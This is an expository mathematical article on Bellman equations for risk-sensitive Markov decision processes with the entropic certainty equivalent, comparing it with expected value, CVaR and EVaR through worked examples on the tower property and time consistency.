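# Bellman equations for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with entropic objectives, and why they do not reduce to expected-value recursions

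## Decision processes, returns and the expected-value Bellman equation

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step a decision maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward, and the system then moves, partly by chance, to a new state. Operations researchers use the model for stock control, queues and machine maintenance. It is also the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program uses the rewards it receives to improve its choices. The theory dates from Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. The classical theory ranks ways of choosing actions by their expected total reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

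An agent who cares only about that average is risk-neutral. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, compare a certain $100 with an even chance of $0 or $200. A risk-neutral agent finds the two equally good, a risk-averse agent takes the certain $100, and a risk-seeking agent takes the gamble. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, cite evidence from psychology, economics and biology for replacing the expectation with a criterion that accounts for risk. The most widely used replacement is the entropic certainty equivalent, (1/β) log E[exp(βX)], where X is the random total reward and β sets the attitude to risk.

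Classical theory is practical because the Bellman equation recursively breaks a long problem into one-step problems. This recursion holds because the expectation obeys a few simple algebraic rules. A criterion that responds to risk is difficult to compute with because it may break some of these rules.

### States, actions and policies

A finite Markov decision process consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is the amount the agent collects on that step; a cost is a negative reward. By the Markov property, both depend on the past only through the current state and action.

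*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses an example small enough to check by hand. A machine is either good or worn, and the owner can keep it or replace it. Keeping a good machine earns 1, and the machine is worn at the next step with probability 0.5. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing a machine in either condition costs 0.5, and the next step starts with a good one.

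A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can be deterministic, giving a single action, or randomised, giving each action a probability, written π(a | s). The most general policies depend on the whole history of states and actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and perhaps the time, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state. For example, replacing a machine whenever it is worn is a stationary policy, but making an exception on the last day makes the policy time-dependent.

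History-dependent policies are hard to use in practice because the number of possible histories, and so the memory needed to store the policy, grows exponentially with the number of steps. The problem still includes them, because an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats, including those that depend on the whole history. It takes a proof to show that a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal in this sense, and the result may not hold if the objective changes.

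### Horizon, discount and return

The horizon T is the number of steps at which the agent acts, and it may be infinite. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later count γ times as much as the same reward now. (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use these letters the other way round, with β for the discount factor and γ for the risk parameter, so their formulas need translating.) Write Sₜ, Aₜ and Rₜ = r(Sₜ, Aₜ) for the state, action and reward at step t. The return from step t is the sum

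Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

up to the horizon. It is a random quantity, since chance and possibly the policy decide which states and actions occur. With infinitely many steps the usual requirement is γ < 1, which keeps the sum finite: if no reward exceeds M in size, no return exceeds M/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, that is 10. With finitely many steps γ may equal 1, and the return is then the plain total.

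Discounting can represent interest on money, but Puterman and Chan also interpret it as random termination, where rewards keep their full size and the process survives each step with probability γ. The reward n steps ahead is then received with probability γⁿ, so the expected total reward up to termination equals the expected discounted return. The total up to termination and the discounted sum over an endless run are still different random quantities with different spreads, so a criterion that responds to spread need not give them the same value.

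One regrouping of the sum carries the whole theory. Everything after the first reward has a common factor γ, and what remains is the return from the next step:

Gₜ = Rₜ + γGₜ₊₁.

So far this is arithmetic about a single run. Expectations come in next.

### Four properties of the expectation

The state value Vₜ(s) of a policy is the expected return from step t when the state is s and the agent follows the policy. The action value Qₜ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy from then on:

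Vₜ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s],  Qₜ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a].

Computing either from the definition would mean listing every possible run of the process. The Bellman equation avoids this. Its derivation uses four properties of the expectation, in which X and Y are random amounts and c is a fixed number.

- The tower property: E[E[X | Y]] = E[X]. Averaging first within each case and then across the cases gives the overall average.
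- Adding constants: E[X + c] = E[X] + c. A sure amount passes straight through.
- Pulling out the discount: E[γX] = γE[X]. The general name, for any positive factor, is positive homogeneity.
- Monotonicity: if X is at least as large as Y whatever happens, then E[X] ≥ E[Y].

Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, say that the tower property, positive homogeneity and monotonicity make the recursion possible. The derivation also needs the rule that adding a constant to a random variable adds the same constant to its expectation, which is easy to use without noticing. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state this property explicitly, as shift additivity, for the risk-sensitive criteria they study.

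### The Bellman equation for a policy

Fix a Markov policy π, and begin with the action value. Substituting the regrouped return into the definition gives

Qₜ(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + γGₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a].

Once the state and action are fixed, r(s, a) is a known number. The rule for adding constants takes it outside:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[γGₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a].

Positive homogeneity takes out the discount factor:

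Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Gₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a].

The remaining expectation covers everything that happens from the next step on. The tower property splits it in two, an inner average over the future from a known next state and an outer average over which state that is:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ E[Gₜ₊₁ | Sₜ₊₁] | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a].

The Markov property does its work here as well. Given the next state, neither the dynamics nor the policy looks back at s and a, so the inner average is simply Vₜ₊₁(Sₜ₊₁). (For a policy that remembered s and a, it would be something more complicated.) Writing the outer average as a sum over next states s′ gives

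Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′).

If the policy is randomised, a second use of the tower property, this time over the choice of action, turns action values into state values: Vₜ(s) = Σ π(a | s) Qₜ(s, a). Putting the two together,

Vₜ(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. This is the Bellman equation for the policy. The value now equals the reward now plus the discounted average of the values one step later.

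The derivation only adds a known number to a random one, so it does not use full additivity, the property that the mean of a sum of two random amounts is the sum of their means even when the amounts depend on each other. This is encouraging for other criteria, because full additivity is a demanding requirement for any that responds to risk.

Additivity does matter when the reward itself is random. With an expected-value objective, one can replace a random reward by its mean without changing the value, and textbooks do so freely. The classical action-value recursion in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) therefore begins with the expected reward E[Rₜ]. An agent whose objective depends on spread cannot make this substitution, because the mean discards the spread of the reward.

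### The best policy

Monotonicity has not yet appeared, because evaluating a fixed policy does not call for it. Choosing a policy does. Write V⋆ₜ(s) for the highest expected return that any policy achieves from state s at step t. The Bellman optimality equation is

V⋆ₜ(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V⋆ₜ₊₁(s′) }.

Its action-value form moves the maximum inside the average:

Q⋆ₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q⋆ₜ₊₁(s′, a′).

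Optimising one step at a time gives the optimal value. After the agent takes action a, any continuation is worth at most V⋆ₜ₊₁(s′) in each next state s′, by definition. By monotonicity, the average value of the continuation over next states is at most the average of V⋆ₜ₊₁(s′), so no continuation does better than the expression in braces. An agent who picks the maximising action and then continues optimally attains the maximum of that expression over actions. Randomising over actions does not help, since the average of several action values cannot exceed the largest.

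Without monotonicity, the argument fails at its first step. Improving the plan for one future state could lower the score of the whole plan, so the agent could not settle tomorrow's choices before considering today's.

### Solving the equations

With a finite horizon, the equations are easy to solve by working backwards from the end, which is called backward induction or dynamic programming. The value after the last step is 0 because no rewards remain. Take the machine with γ = 0.9. With one step left, the owner keeps it in either state, and the values are 1 for good and 0.2 for worn. With two steps left, keeping a good machine is worth 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2) = 1.54. For a worn one, keeping gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 and replacing gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, so replacing is slightly better. With three steps left, the values are 1.873 and 0.886. The best policy depends on the time because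 a replacement on the last step leaves no later steps in which to benefit from it.

An endless process has no last step from which to start backward induction. *Discounted MDP* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by interpreting the discount as random stopping, which makes the horizon random. But the future looks the same from every step, so the best value does not depend on t, and the same unknown function appears on both sides of the equation. Solving the equation means finding a function that the right-hand side maps to itself.

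The Bellman operator makes this precise. It is the map T that takes any guess V at the state values and returns a new one:

(TV)(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }.

The optimal value function is a fixed point of T, so TV⋆ = V⋆. T is also a contraction, which means it shrinks the distance between any two guesses V and W, measured as the largest gap in any state, by a factor of at most γ. Suppose that V exceeds W by at most c in every state. Monotonicity gives TV ≤ T(W + c). Raising every next-state value by c adds the constant γc to the discounted future, and a constant can be taken out of the expectation, so T(W + c) = TW + γc. Hence TV exceeds TW by at most γc, and the same argument works with V and W exchanged.

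By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction of this kind has exactly one fixed point, and value iteration, which applies the contraction repeatedly, converges to it from any starting guess. For the machine, starting from zero, value iteration produces the same numbers as the backward induction above, (1, 0.2), (1.54, 0.4) and (1.873, 0.886), and converges to (5.3448, 4.3103). The best policy keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one, for which replacing beats keeping by 0.231. The number of rounds needed depends heavily on the discount factor. To come within 0.01 of the limit, Rawat needed 6 rounds at γ = 0.5, 59 at γ = 0.9 and 847 at γ = 0.99.

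A finite discounted process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, so a table with one action per state does as well as any policy that uses the full history. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give conditions, mainly compact action sets and some continuity, under which such a policy also exists for processes with infinitely many states.

The contraction argument used monotonicity and the rule for constants, but not the tower property or the rule that pulls out the discount. A recursion built on another criterion can therefore have a unique fixed point that is easy to compute but differs from the criterion applied to the total return. For the expectation, the two are equal because all four properties hold.

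The classical recursion keeps only the mean return at each step. With two steps left, the good machine's value of 1.54 is the mean of two possible returns, 1.9 if the machine stays good and 1.18 if it wears out. A machine that paid 1.54 for certain would have the same value, but a risk-averse owner would prefer it and would want a recursion that reflects this preference. Hau and colleagues observe that most risk measures lack at least one of the properties needed to derive the Bellman equation, so replacing the expectation with a risk measure is a bigger change than it looks.

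## The entropic certainty equivalent

A risk-averse owner values the good machine's two-step return, an even chance of 1.9 or 1.18, at less than its mean of 1.54. Economists calculate how much less using a utility function u, which maps each amount x to its worth to the agent, and they rank gambles by expected utility, E[u(X)]. Utility has no natural unit, so they convert expected utility back into money. The certainty equivalent of X, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), is the sure amount whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility.

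The entropic certainty equivalent comes from an exponential utility,

u(x) = (exp(βx) − 1)/β, with β ≠ 0.

This function increases in x whatever the sign of β. For negative β it flattens as x grows, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. To invert it, look for the sure amount z with u(z) = E[u(X)]:

(exp(βz) − 1)/β = (E[exp(βX)] − 1)/β.

The division by β and the −1 cancel, which leaves exp(βz) = E[exp(βX)], and taking logarithms gives

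z = ρ_β[X] = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)].

At β = −1 the owner's two-step return is worth 1.477.

A gamble X that pays 2 or −0.5 with equal probability has a mean of 0.75. At β = −1, the average of exp(−X) is ½(0.135 + 1.649) = 0.892, so the certainty equivalent is −log(0.892) = 0.114. An agent with this β would give up the gamble for any sure amount above 0.114.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz define the degree of risk aversion by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″(x)/u′(x), the usual measure of how strongly a utility function bends. Here it equals −β at every x, so the agent's aversion to a given gamble does not depend on how much it already has. Economists call this property constant absolute risk aversion. Howard and Matheson brought the criterion to Markov decision processes in 1972 with *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which maximises "certain equivalent reward" under constant risk sensitivity.

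### Sign conventions

Researchers have not agreed on a sign convention for β, as Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*. They follow the actuarial literature, in which a positive β means risk aversion, and so do Hau and colleagues. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) and *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) use the formula derived above, in which a negative β means risk aversion.

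Finance adds a second sign change. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) defines the risk of a position as the money one must add to make it acceptable, so a larger number is worse and the entropic risk measure is minus the certainty equivalent. *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007) also replaces the risk parameter with its inverse, the risk tolerance.

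In the table, b stands for a source's own risk parameter, t for a risk tolerance and C for a cost.

| Formula | Risk-averse when | To obtain ρ_β[X] | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/β) log E[exp(βX)], to maximise | β < 0 | no change | Granados and Pacheco; Marthe and colleagues |
| −(1/b) log E[exp(−bX)], to maximise | b > 0 | β = −b | Hau and colleagues; Bahrami and colleagues; Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz |
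| (1/b) log E[exp(−bX)], to minimise | b > 0 | β = −b, then flip the sign of the result | finance, where risk is a capital requirement |
| t log E[exp(−X/t)], to minimise | t > 0 | β = −1/t, then flip the sign of the result | *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* |
| (1/b) log E[exp(bC)], to minimise | b > 0 | X = −C and β = −b, then flip the sign of the result | control problems with costs |

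The formulas in the first and last rows look identical, but a positive parameter means risk seeking for a reward and risk aversion for a cost.

### Distance from the mean

The certainty equivalent rises with β, from the worst possible outcome as β goes to −∞ to the best as β goes to +∞. For the gamble above it is −0.431 at β = −10, 0.114 at β = −1, 0.672 at β = −0.1 and 1.386 at β = 1. To see the lower limit, let m be the worst outcome and p its probability. For negative β the average of exp(βX) lies between p·exp(βm) and exp(βm), so ρ_β[X] lies between m and m + (log p)/β, and (log p)/β vanishes as β goes to −∞. The same argument gives the upper limit.

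Near β = 0 the measure approaches the mean. Expanding the exponential and then the logarithm in powers of β gives

ρ_β[X] = E[X] + (β/2) Var[X] + terms of order β² and higher.

The higher terms depend on skewness and other features of the distribution. At β = −0.1, the first two terms give 0.6719 for the gamble, and the exact value is 0.6721. At β = −1, they give −0.031, but the exact value is positive, so an agent using the approximation would refuse a gamble that the exact criterion accepts. For a Gaussian amount X with mean μ and variance σ², the higher terms are all zero, so ρ_β[X] = μ + βσ²/2 exactly.

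The difference between the certainty equivalent and the mean is the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality, by which ρ_β[X] ≤ E[X] for negative β and ρ_β[X] ≥ E[X] for positive β. Hoeffding's lemma limits its size. If X always lies between x_min and x_max, the lemma states that

E[exp(βX)] ≤ exp(βE[X] + β²(x_max − x_min)²/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by β shows that the gap is at most |β|(x_max − x_min)²/8. Hau and colleagues prove the risk-averse case. For the gamble at β = −1, the bound is 0.781 and the actual gap is 0.636. The bound is useful only when |β| times the range x_max − x_min is small. Once that product passes 8, the bound exceeds the range. At β = −10 the bound is 7.8, although the worst outcome is only 1.25 below the mean.

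### Which rules of the expectation survive

The classical Bellman equation relies on the tower property, the rule for constants, the rule for pulling out the discount factor, and monotonicity. The entropic certainty equivalent also has the tower property, though this requires a separate proof. It keeps the rule for constants and monotonicity, but the discount factor can no longer be pulled out in general.

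The entropic certainty equivalent ρ_β is monotone, meaning that if X ≥ Y in every outcome, then ρ_β[X] ≥ ρ_β[Y]. When β is negative, exp(βX) ≤ exp(βY), so E[exp(βX)] ≤ E[exp(βY)]. Taking logarithms preserves this order, and multiplying by the negative number 1/β reverses it, which gives ρ_β[X] ≥ ρ_β[Y]. When β is positive, every step preserves the order.

Adding a constant c to X adds c to its entropic certainty equivalent. Since exp(β(X + c)) = exp(βc)·exp(βX), the factor exp(βc) comes out of the expectation and the logarithm turns it back into c, so ρ_β[X + c] = ρ_β[X] + c. According to *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017), a certainty equivalent has this property essentially only when the utility is linear or exponential, and it is positively homogeneous only when the utility is a logarithm or a power, including the linear case. Only the linear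 utility gives both properties, and its certainty equivalent is the mean.

The measure is also additive for independent amounts. If X and Y are independent, the average of exp(βX)·exp(βY) is the product of the averages, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum: ρ_β[X + Y] = ρ_β[X] + ρ_β[Y]. An agent choosing between two gambles can then ignore any independent risk it carries elsewhere, because that risk adds the same amount to both scores. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) studied rules that assign a number to each bounded random amount based only on its distribution and leave constants unchanged. They proved that every such rule that is monotone and additive for independent amounts is a weighted average of entropic certainty equivalents, with the mean, minimum and maximum included in the family. Boundedness matters because, for any β other than 0,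 some thick-tailed distributions have an infinite ρ_β even though all their moments are finite. In a finite process, the return is bounded if the horizon is finite or the discount factor is below 1.

Additivity fails for dependent amounts. Two independent plays of the gamble are worth 0.229 at β = −1, twice the value of one. A single play at double stakes, which pays 4 or −1, is worth −0.314. The agent would accept the two independent plays but refuse the doubled one, although both options have a mean of 1.5. Spreading the stake over independent plays reduces the chance of losing the full 1 from a half to a quarter.

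### Scaling, dollars and cents

The doubled gamble also shows that ρ_β is not positively homogeneous. There is an exact replacement for the missing rule. For any c > 0,

ρ_β[cX] = (1/β) log E[exp(βcX)] = c · (1/(cβ)) log E[exp(cβX)] = c ρ_{cβ}[X].

We can move a factor c outside the measure if we change the risk parameter from β to cβ. The rule for the discounted return depends on this identity.

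Hau and colleagues point to an awkward consequence, which is that changing the unit from dollars to cents can reverse the agent's preference. Suppose the agent must choose between the gamble and a sure 10 cents. In dollars, at β = −1, the gamble is worth 0.114 and the alternative 0.10, so the agent gambles. If the same amounts are recorded in cents and β stays at −1, the identity gives the gamble a value of 100 × ρ_{−100}[X], which is −49.3 cents, and the agent takes the sure 10 cents.

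The two calculations describe different agents because β is measured in units of one over money. An agent with β = −1 per dollar has β = −0.01 per cent, and with that value the gamble is worth 11.4 cents, the same as in the dollar calculation. The reversal comes from converting the reward to cents without converting β. Rescaling rewards is routine in reinforcement learning and leaves a risk-neutral optimum unchanged, but under an entropic objective a designer who does it without adjusting β may change the best policy without noticing.

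### Three neighbouring criteria

Mean minus variance, E[X] − (λ/2) Var[X] with λ > 0, matches the first two terms of the expansion when λ = −β. Used as a criterion in its own right, it is not monotone, which *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) attributes to the behavior of the standard deviation. With λ = 1, a free ticket that pays 10 or nothing with equal chance scores 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, so the agent would pay to avoid a ticket that can never lose money. The ticket's entropic certainty equivalent at β = −1 is 0.693. The criterion fails because large gains above the mean add as much to the variance as equally large shortfalls. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that, for amounts that never exceed their mean by more than 1, the criterion with λ = 1 coincides with a monotone one.

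Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes, or (1/α) times the integral of the quantiles of X from level 0 to level α. For the gamble at α = 0.75, this tail contains all the probability on −0.5 and half of the probability on 2, so CVaR is 0.333. Some authors, including Hau and colleagues, write α for the remaining fraction, so their level 0.9 means the worst tenth. CVaR scales with the unit of X, does not depend on the values above the tail, and lacks the tower property.

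Entropic value at risk (EVaR) uses ρ_β but does not fix β:

EVaR_α[X] = sup over β < 0 of { ρ_β[X] − (1/β) log α }.

The expression in braces comes from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the probability of a low outcome: P(X ≤ ℓ) ≤ exp(−βℓ)·E[exp(βX)] for any β < 0. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for ℓ gives the expression. Each β yields a level that X falls to or below with probability at most α, and EVaR is the highest of these levels. EVaR never exceeds CVaR at the same α. For the gamble at α = 0.75, EVaR is −0.149, attained near β = −0.73.

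EVaR is positively homogeneous, although the entropic risk measure it is built from is not. By the scaling identity, multiplying X by c > 0 divides the optimal β by c and multiplies EVaR by c. Like CVaR, EVaR lacks the tower property.

### Gains and objections

Granados and Pacheco motivate risk-averse agents with driving, robotics and finance, where a good average does not make up for a catastrophic run. With a negative β, the agent gives bad returns exponentially more weight. Setting ℓ = ρ_β[X] − d in Chernoff's inequality shows that the return falls short of its certainty equivalent by d or more with probability at most exp(−|β|d). The computational advantage matters just as much. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) identifies an exact Bellman recursion on the original states as the measure's structural advantage, but also notes that the sample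 complexity of learning grows exponentially with the horizon.

Hau and colleagues report that practitioners rarely use the measure, and they attribute this to its lack of positive homogeneity, meaning that multiplying the rewards by a positive constant does not generally multiply the certainty equivalent by the same constant. If only the units change, converting β along with the rewards answers the objection. Opinions differ on whether a risk measure should scale when the stakes themselves change. A risk measure is called coherent if it is monotone, positively homogeneous and additive for constants, and if it rewards diversification. Many authors treat coherence as a mark of quality. (Mu and colleagues call the entropic measure coherent in passing, but it is not, because it is not positively homogeneous.) Föllmer and Weber question positive homogeneity because under a coherent measure an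 acceptable position remains acceptable at any multiple, however large. By that standard, the agent that accepts the gamble once but refuses it at double stakes is behaving sensibly. Constant absolute risk aversion is harder to defend, because it gives a person with $100 and a person with $100 million the same attitude to a $50 bet.

Choosing β is the harder problem. A farmer can say what chance of a harvest below two tons is tolerable, but few people could name their β. The exponential guarantee gives a rough starting point. Setting β = −3/d is enough to keep the chance of falling d short of the certainty equivalent below 5 per cent, though it is usually more cautious than necessary. Hau and colleagues know of no general method for finding the β that corresponds to a given level of EVaR, and in their experiments they arbitrarily set it to 0.5, in their sign convention.

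Marthe and colleagues avoid choosing β in advance. In a finite process with a finite horizon, the optimal policy changes at only finitely many values of β, so they compute the set of optimal policies and pick one using a criterion that is easy to understand, such as the probability of ending below a threshold. The policy they pick is optimal for some β, but a policy outside the set may do better on the chosen criterion.

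## The tower property

An agent can compute the entropic certainty equivalent in two stages, just as it can compute an expectation, first within each possible next state and then across the states. It must use the certainty equivalent with the same β in both stages.

### Statement and proof

Let Y stand for information that arrives before the agent knows the outcome X, such as the identity of the next state. The conditional certainty equivalent replaces the expectation in the definition by a conditional one:

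ρ_β[X | Y] = (1/β) log E[exp(βX) | Y].

For each value y, this is the sure amount that an agent who has learned Y = y finds exactly as good as X. Before Y arrives, the agent does not know which of these amounts will apply, so ρ_β[X | Y] is itself a random amount and has a certainty equivalent. The tower property says that this second certainty equivalent is the original one:

ρ_β[X] = ρ_β[ρ_β[X | Y]].

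The proof takes three lines:

ρ_β[ρ_β[X | Y]] = (1/β) log E[exp(β · (1/β) log E[exp(βX) | Y])]

= (1/β) log E[E[exp(βX) | Y]]

= (1/β) log E[exp(βX)] = ρ_β[X].

In ρ_β[ρ_β[X | Y]], the outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm, leaving an average of conditional averages that the ordinary tower property reduces to a single average. This holds whether β is positive or negative. The same cancellation works when the agent already knows Y, so ρ_β[ρ_β[X | Y, Z] | Y] = ρ_β[X | Y], and the nested evaluations of a process with many steps collapse one step at a time.

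### A two-step tree

From the start, the process moves to state u or state d with equal probability. State u gives a reward of 2. In state d, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 2 or −0.5 with equal probability. We set β = −1 and assume the agent plans to gamble.

Overall, the return X is 2 with probability ¾ and −0.5 with probability ¼. The average of exp(−X) is 0.75 × 0.1353 + 0.25 × 1.6487 = 0.5137, and its negative logarithm is 0.666.

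Working backwards, we first replace the gamble in d with its certainty equivalent, 0.114, while u is worth 2. For an even chance of 2 or 0.114, the average of e⁻ˣ is ½(0.1353 + 0.8920) = 0.5137, so the certainty equivalent is again 0.666.

The whole return has a mean of 1.375 and a certainty equivalent of 0.666, so the risk adjustment is 0.709. Of this, 0.318 comes from the gamble in d, weighted by the chance of reaching it, and 0.391 comes from the first step, which determines whether the process lands in u or d. Averaging the certainty equivalents of u and d gives ½(2 + 0.114) = 1.057, which is too high because it omits the first-step risk. Taking the certainty equivalent of the two mean returns, 2 and 0.75, gives 1.191, which is too high because it omits the risk inside d.

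Both stages must also use the same β. With β = −1 in state d and β = −0.5 at the start, the backward calculation gives 0.843. A single calculation on the whole return gives 1.032 with β = −0.5 and 0.666 with β = −1, so the mixed calculation matches neither. *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2009) proves that, if an agent's risk parameter follows a fixed schedule over time, the tower property holds only when the parameter is constant. In the terms used here, if risk aversion grows over time, as in the example, the two-stage value is no higher than the one-stage value at the starting β. If risk aversion shrinks, the two-stage value is no lower.

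### The same tree under CVaR

At α = 0.5, CVaR averages only the worst half of the outcomes. The "conditional" in its name refers to this tail, not to information such as Y. Under this criterion, the agent's ranking of the two options depends on when it compares them.

| Criterion | Gamble, valued at the start | Safe option, valued at the start | Gamble, valued in d | Safe option, valued in d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
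| Mean | 1.375 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Entropic, β = −1 | 0.666 | 0.992 | 0.114 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The risk-neutral agent gambles, the entropic agent plays safe, and neither changes its choice on reaching d. The CVaR agent plans to gamble because 0.75 exceeds 0.5. If it reaches d and applies CVaR again to what remains, it compares −0.5 with 0.5 and takes the safe option. It therefore follows a plan whose CVaR at the start was only 0.5.

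The reversal occurs because the worst half of outcomes changes when the agent reaches d. At the start, the worst half of all runs is the runs through d, since u pays the highest amount available. The CVaR of the whole return is therefore the mean return in d, and the agent plans for d as if it were risk-neutral there. Once the agent is in d, CVaR covers only the worst half of the outcomes still possible, which for the gamble is the loss of 0.5. Applying CVaR once, to the whole return, gives the gambling plan 0.75. Applying it at both stages gives −0.5, the mean of the worse half of the pair 2 and −0.5, so the tower property fails by 1.25.

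*Multistage stochastic programs with the entropic risk measure*, by Dowson, Morton and Pagnoncelli, gives an example in which the agent's only decision is which of two cost trees to pick. In both trees, the first cost is 2 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. In tree A, the second cost is 5 or 4 after the 2, and 3 or 2 after the 0. In tree B, it is 6 or 3 after the 2, and 4 or 1 after the 0. The larger second cost always has probability 0.1. The mean of the worst tenth of the total costs is 6.1 for A and 5.3 for B, so B is better. Applying the same criterion step by step gives 7 for A and 8 for B, so A is better. The entropic measure, with the equivalent of β = −1, gives 4.01 for A and 3.92 for B whether it is applied to the total costs or step by step, so B is better both ways.

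Many programs for large multistage problems apply CVaR at every stage for speed. A retirement saver may care only about the fund's value on the last day, and such a program would optimise a different objective. Under the entropic measure, the stage-by-stage calculation also solves the end-of-horizon problem.

### Time consistency

The agent in the table drops its plan even though it has learned nothing it had not allowed for. Time consistency rules this out. It requires that if the agent will value plan A at least as highly as plan B whichever state comes next, it also values A at least as highly as B now. In the tree, the agent values the safe plan and the gambling plan equally in u and prefers the safe plan in d, yet under CVaR it prefers the gambling plan at the start.

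The entropic certainty equivalent passes the test. If ρ_β[A | Y] ≥ ρ_β[B | Y] in every case, then by the tower property and monotonicity

ρ_β[A] = ρ_β[ρ_β[A | Y]] ≥ ρ_β[ρ_β[B | Y]] = ρ_β[B].

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that time consistency and the tower property are equivalent for any risk measure that meets three conditions. It must be monotone, it must give zero the value zero, and adding a known amount to X must add the same amount to its value. To see why time consistency implies the tower property, let Z = ρ[X | Y]. Once Y is known, Z is a sure amount and is worth itself, so X and Z have the same value whatever Y is. Time consistency then requires them to have the same value before Y is known, so ρ[X] = ρ[Z] = ρ[ρ[X | Y]]. Because of this equivalence, some authors use one name for both properties.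 Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), for example, call the tower property strong time consistency in *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control*.

Time consistency of evaluations, as defined above, differs slightly from time consistency of choices. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) defines the latter as the agent doing tomorrow what it assumed today that it would do. An agent can therefore make consistent choices under CVaR by changing how it applies the criterion. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) distinguishes three ways of applying it. A precommitted agent always judges everything from the initial state, so in the tree it gambles in d. A nested agent applies CVaR afresh at each step to the values that follow, so it plans the safe option and takes it. Both choose consistently. The third agent, which looks at the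 same tail at every stage without accounting for its own later evaluations, does not.

Acciaio and Penner also consider weaker requirements, which CVaR fails too. One is that a position the agent will accept in every state tomorrow should be acceptable today. Suppose the agent accepts any position with a score of at least 0. Take the same two equally likely states, and let d pay 0 for certain while u pays −10 with probability 0.1 and 2.5 otherwise. The mean of the worst half is 0 in each state, so the agent will accept the position tomorrow in either state. At the start, the worst half contains all of the −10 outcomes and otherwise only zeros, so the score is −1 and the agent refuses. The entropic measure meets this requirement, because a conditional value of at least 0 in every state gives a value of at least 0 at the start.

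Shapiro and Li (2026) point out in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that whether a plan counts as inconsistent depends on how the agent evaluates things later. For a broad class of measures that includes CVaR, they take a policy that no other policy uniformly beats and construct later evaluations under which it remains optimal. In the tree, the agent would keep its plan if it judged the options in d by their means, since the gamble's mean of 0.75 exceeds 0.5. But the agent's caution in d then depends on what might have happened in u, a state it can no longer reach. If u had paid −5 instead of 2, the worst half would have been entirely in u, and the agent would have had no reason at the start to care what it did in d. The entropic agent does not need to remember u, because it uses the same β in every state.

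### Why the tower property is not enough

Hau and colleagues prove the tower property by writing the risk measure as u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) and cancelling u with u⁻¹, which works for any strictly increasing utility u, not only the exponential. The certainty equivalent for logarithmic utility, exp(E[log X]), therefore has the tower property too, but an agent that maximizes it still cannot plan by assigning one value to each state.

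Suppose this agent collects an amount w on the way to d and cares about its final total. With w = 1, the gamble leads to a total of 3 or 0.5, with a certainty equivalent of √(3 × 0.5) = 1.225, and the safe option leads to 1.5. With w = 10, the gamble has a certainty equivalent of √(12 × 9.5) = 10.677, and the safe option leads to 10.5. The agent chooses the safe option in d if w is below 2.5 and gambles if it is above. Because its best action depends on past rewards, a recursion would work only if the state included a running total, which would make the table of values larger.

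The entropic measure's rule for constants extends to any amount c(Y) that the agent knows once it has learned Y:

ρ_β[c(Y) + X | Y] = c(Y) + ρ_β[X | Y].

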